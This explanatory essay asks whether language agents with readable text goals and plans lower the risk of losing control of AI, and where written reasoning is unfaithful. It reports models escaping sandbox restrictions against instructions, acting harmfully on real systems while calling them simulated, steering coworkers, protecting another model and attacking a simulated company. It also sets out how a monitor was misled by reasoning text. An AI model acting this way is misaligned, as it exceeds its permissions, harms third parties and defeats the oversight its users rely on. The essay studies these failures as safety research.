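In a 2023 essay on the future of language models, Owen Cotton-Barratt asked where a system's agency could come from if the underlying model was not an agent. The model might be imitating a person from its training text. Fine-tuning might have selected for agency, since agency helps with most tasks. Or programmers might have built it in by giving the model an explicit goal, prompting it for plans, and using other prompts to carry them out.

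Cotton-Barratt considered imitation mostly unimportant, because it was unlikely to produce very competent agents unless people tried hard. Fine-tuning was more frightening, because developers would select for results without learning what goals the network had acquired. Scaffolding seemed much safer to Cotton-Barratt. A scaffolded system plans in ordinary English and passes goals and subgoals between its parts as text, so people can read its plans and rewrite its goals. The computation behind each sentence stays hidden, but Cotton-Barratt thought it might be much less agent-like than the system as a whole.

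The essay therefore advised developers to fine-tune models for truthful and helpful answers, but not for success at large real-world tasks. It also cautioned about automated searches for better scaffolds. If a program tries thousands of scaffolds on one task and keeps the best, the winning scaffold may pursue the task in ways that do not appear in any of its messages.

Cotton-Barratt added that real systems would probably mix these sources. If the top-level agency came from fine-tuning, the system might have an incentive to misrepresent its thoughts, and reading them would be less useful.

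### From readable goals to a lower risk of catastrophe

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, turned a similar idea into an estimate in 2023. They began with Carlsmith's 2021 analysis of how people might lose control of artificial general intelligence. Once such systems exist, a catastrophe requires four things, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones:

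- It is much harder to build systems that are unlikely to seek power than to build equally capable systems without that property.
- Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power.
- Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity.
- This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents make the first three less likely because they avoid or reduce three known problems with trained systems.

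A reward may not capture what its designers want. Researchers who wanted an agent to stack a red brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. A language agent can take the instruction in English, and its model has learned enough about bricks not to confuse flipping with stacking.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. For example, an agent that learned to open chests where keys were scarce kept collecting keys where they were plentiful. A language agent that has learned from text that keys are for opening chests should stop collecting them when it has enough.

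The remaining problem is that people cannot read a neural network's reasons. But a language agent stores its goals and plans as sentences, so a person or a weaker AI could read them and disable the agent if it planned to seek power.

| | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
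| They disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

They conclude that the risk should fall by about a factor of ten. Their two examples give factors of about 200 and 5, so the factor of ten is a judgement illustrated by the examples rather than calculated from them. The result also depends heavily on what developers build. A 20% chance that the first general systems would be conventionally trained ones with Carlsmith's 10% risk would alone contribute 0.2 × 10% = 2% to the total risk, which is 40 times the lower estimate.

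### Aims that the text does not show

The language model inside the agent might have goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a future GPT-10 that slips its own aims into a plan for a Valentine's Day party. They reply that nobody tells the model that its answers steer an agent, and that its weights do not change while the agent runs. The model would have to write any long plan into the agent's memory, where people could find it. They also suggest having an older model such as GPT-4 check every plan for danger.

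A forum commenter answered that a capable model could work out from its prompt that a program is calling it repeatedly, for example if the prompt lists several failed attempts at a problem and they are the ideas the model would have tried first. The model might not need to store a secret plan if it would arrive at the same plan each time it read the prompt. The commenter also predicted that developers would use reinforcement learning to make such agents powerful.

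That prediction was right, which considerably weakens the original reply. A model that has practised calling tools in training has had ample opportunity to learn that its outputs cause actions, so ignorance of this is no longer much of a safeguard. In case studies from the summer of 2026, Anthropic describes models that pursued their own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. These cases are concrete examples of the worry, but they don't show how often such behaviour happens in ordinary use.

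### Whether written reasoning shows what drives an action

Reasoning text can mislead even if the model has no secret aims. Researchers call the text faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. A common test adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that the answer is probably B, and checks whether a model that follows the hint mentions it in its reasoning.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini knew of an early experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 failed to mention that hints in their prompts had biased their answers. They were not very worried, because they thought an agent's prompts would not contain such hints and they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4.

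Later results are less reassuring. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that models trained to reason by reinforcement learning mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20% of the time. Such models still seem more faithful than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison where three reasoning models did substantially better than their non-reasoning counterparts, though it tested only hints about what the user thought.

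The faithfulness of a model's written reasoning also depends on how difficult the task is. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, while in other cases a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. Agents' reasoning should therefore tend to be faithful, because long tasks are hard to do without writing anything down. But a model might need to write out how to do a task without having to write out why it treats the task as acceptable.

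An incident that Anthropic analysed in September 2026 shows how large this gap can be. During a cybersecurity test, the prompt stated that Claude Mythos 5 had no internet access, but a configuration error left the model connected to real systems, and it took harmful actions against some of them. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described these systems as simulated. Anthropic first reported that Claude appeared to believe this, but later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model said.

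The follow-up experiments compared the model's reasoning with other evidence:

- Separate copies of the model, looking at each tool result in isolation, judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly did so in about 1% of its actions.
- At one point in the record, researchers added evidence that the systems were real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went on to act outside the test environment about 45% of the time either way. It always gave up its original route when a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet.
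- An automated monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when it could not.

The monitor result is a particular problem for the safety case because the model's readable reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was wrong. No user had put a biasing hint in the prompt, though the false statement about internet access may have had a similar effect. The model's own earlier actions also seem to have shaped how it interpreted new evidence. In a related incident with another model, however, the same monitor would probably have noticed the harm only because that model wrote about it. Monitors should therefore read the reasoning but also judge the actions without it.

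Editing an agent's instructions also has limits. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A scaffold can repeat the reminder at every step, which is an advantage of keeping instructions in text.

### The pressure to train

Cotton-Barratt's main doubt about the strategy came from the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson". Sutton claims that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have kept overtaking systems with human knowledge built into them. A hand-written scaffold contains such knowledge, so developers might get better results by training the whole system together. Its parts might then exchange messages that no person could follow.

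Cotton-Barratt did not think this made the strategy hopeless. An automated search could be limited to readable scaffolds, and people might accept some loss of performance in return for transparency. Because scaffolds were a good substitute for risky training, norms against that training might also be politically possible.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accepted that investment would shift to reinforcement learning if its agents performed better, but they expected language agents to win, partly because customers and governments prefer systems that can explain themselves. Developers combined the two approaches. They kept the language and the tool calls but trained the models to act, largely for the reason Gwern had given in the argument about tools and agents.

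Developers can still try to ensure that a model's reasoning text reflects how the model actually reasons. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company works hard to avoid training on this text, because doing so could teach the model to hide its actual reasoning. It nevertheless found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on reasoning text.

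### Releasing and testing models that anyone can wrap

One proposal for avoiding dangerous agents is to build only oracles, systems that answer questions but cannot affect the world. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini worry that an oracle might unexpectedly develop goals as it improves. A simpler problem is that its users can connect it to tools.

Before releasing a model, a developer therefore needs to ask what the model could do in a loop, even if the developer offers only a chat window. The form of release matters a great deal, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can check inputs and outputs and cut off a user. Once it has published the weights, users can run any loop in private, and the developer cannot take the model back.

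A safeguard's coverage also depends on whether it comes with the model or is part of the scaffold. Anthropic's released models come with classifiers that check inputs and outputs, which should work regardless of who wrote the loop. Claude Code's auto mode has another classifier that judges each proposed action, but it is part of the scaffold, so someone who writes their own loop doesn't get it. Anthropic ran the auto mode classifier on the records of its incidents and found that it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of an internal research model's.

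Tests of the model alone are not enough for such decisions. An unsuitable scaffold can halve a model's score, as the comparisons of scaffolds showed, so a reassuring result may only mean that the testers built a poor one. Testers should try several good scaffolds, allow some margin for better ones, and repeat important tests as scaffolds improve. Repeating the tests is less useful after the weights are public, because the developer can no longer withdraw the model if the result is bad.

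Ease of use also helps people with bad intentions, and a readable goal offers little protection when one of them wrote it. A critic, Yum, argued that making AI easier to align makes it easier to misuse, since an aligned system does what its user wants. Kirk-Giannini replied that the original paper was only about losing control of AI. This is a fair defence of the paper, but a developer deciding whether to release a system has to consider both risks.

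Wrappers work better with some models than with others, which gives developers some control. Base models fix far fewer bugs than versions with further training, so a developer can limit what users get from a wrapper by withholding that training. But if the weights are published, other people can do the training themselves.

### Trained persistence in the agents of 2026

The agents of 2026 fit the mixed picture that worried Cotton-Barratt. They still usually get their goals for a task as text, but some of their persistence comes from training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on a problem for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, a closed environment for running programs. This model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way out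 of the sandbox.

In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark and had instructions to post its results only to OpenAI's Slack. It instead followed the benchmark's own instructions to submit publicly, and spent about an hour getting past the restrictions that should have prevented this.

Anyone could have read the goal in this case, but reading it would not have revealed what the model was going to do, because no prompt or scaffold told it to defeat the restrictions. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi attributes the behaviour to training the model not to give up. Greater ability probably contributed too, since OpenAI writes that earlier models had failed to find a weakness in the sandbox.

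Anthropic has more direct evidence about training. It trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to exploit flaws in its tasks, then put it in a simulated cybersecurity exercise that it could not complete honestly. This version attacked a simulated outside company in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 and seven other production models never did.

Training tasks are text and code, so people can inspect them much as they inspect scaffolds, though they cannot tell from the tasks what a model will learn. There are a great many tasks to inspect, and by the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing them faster than it could vet them. During a freeze of about a month, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as rewards for cheating.

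OpenAI paused access to its model, then changed both the model and the system around it. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something a user would never approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.
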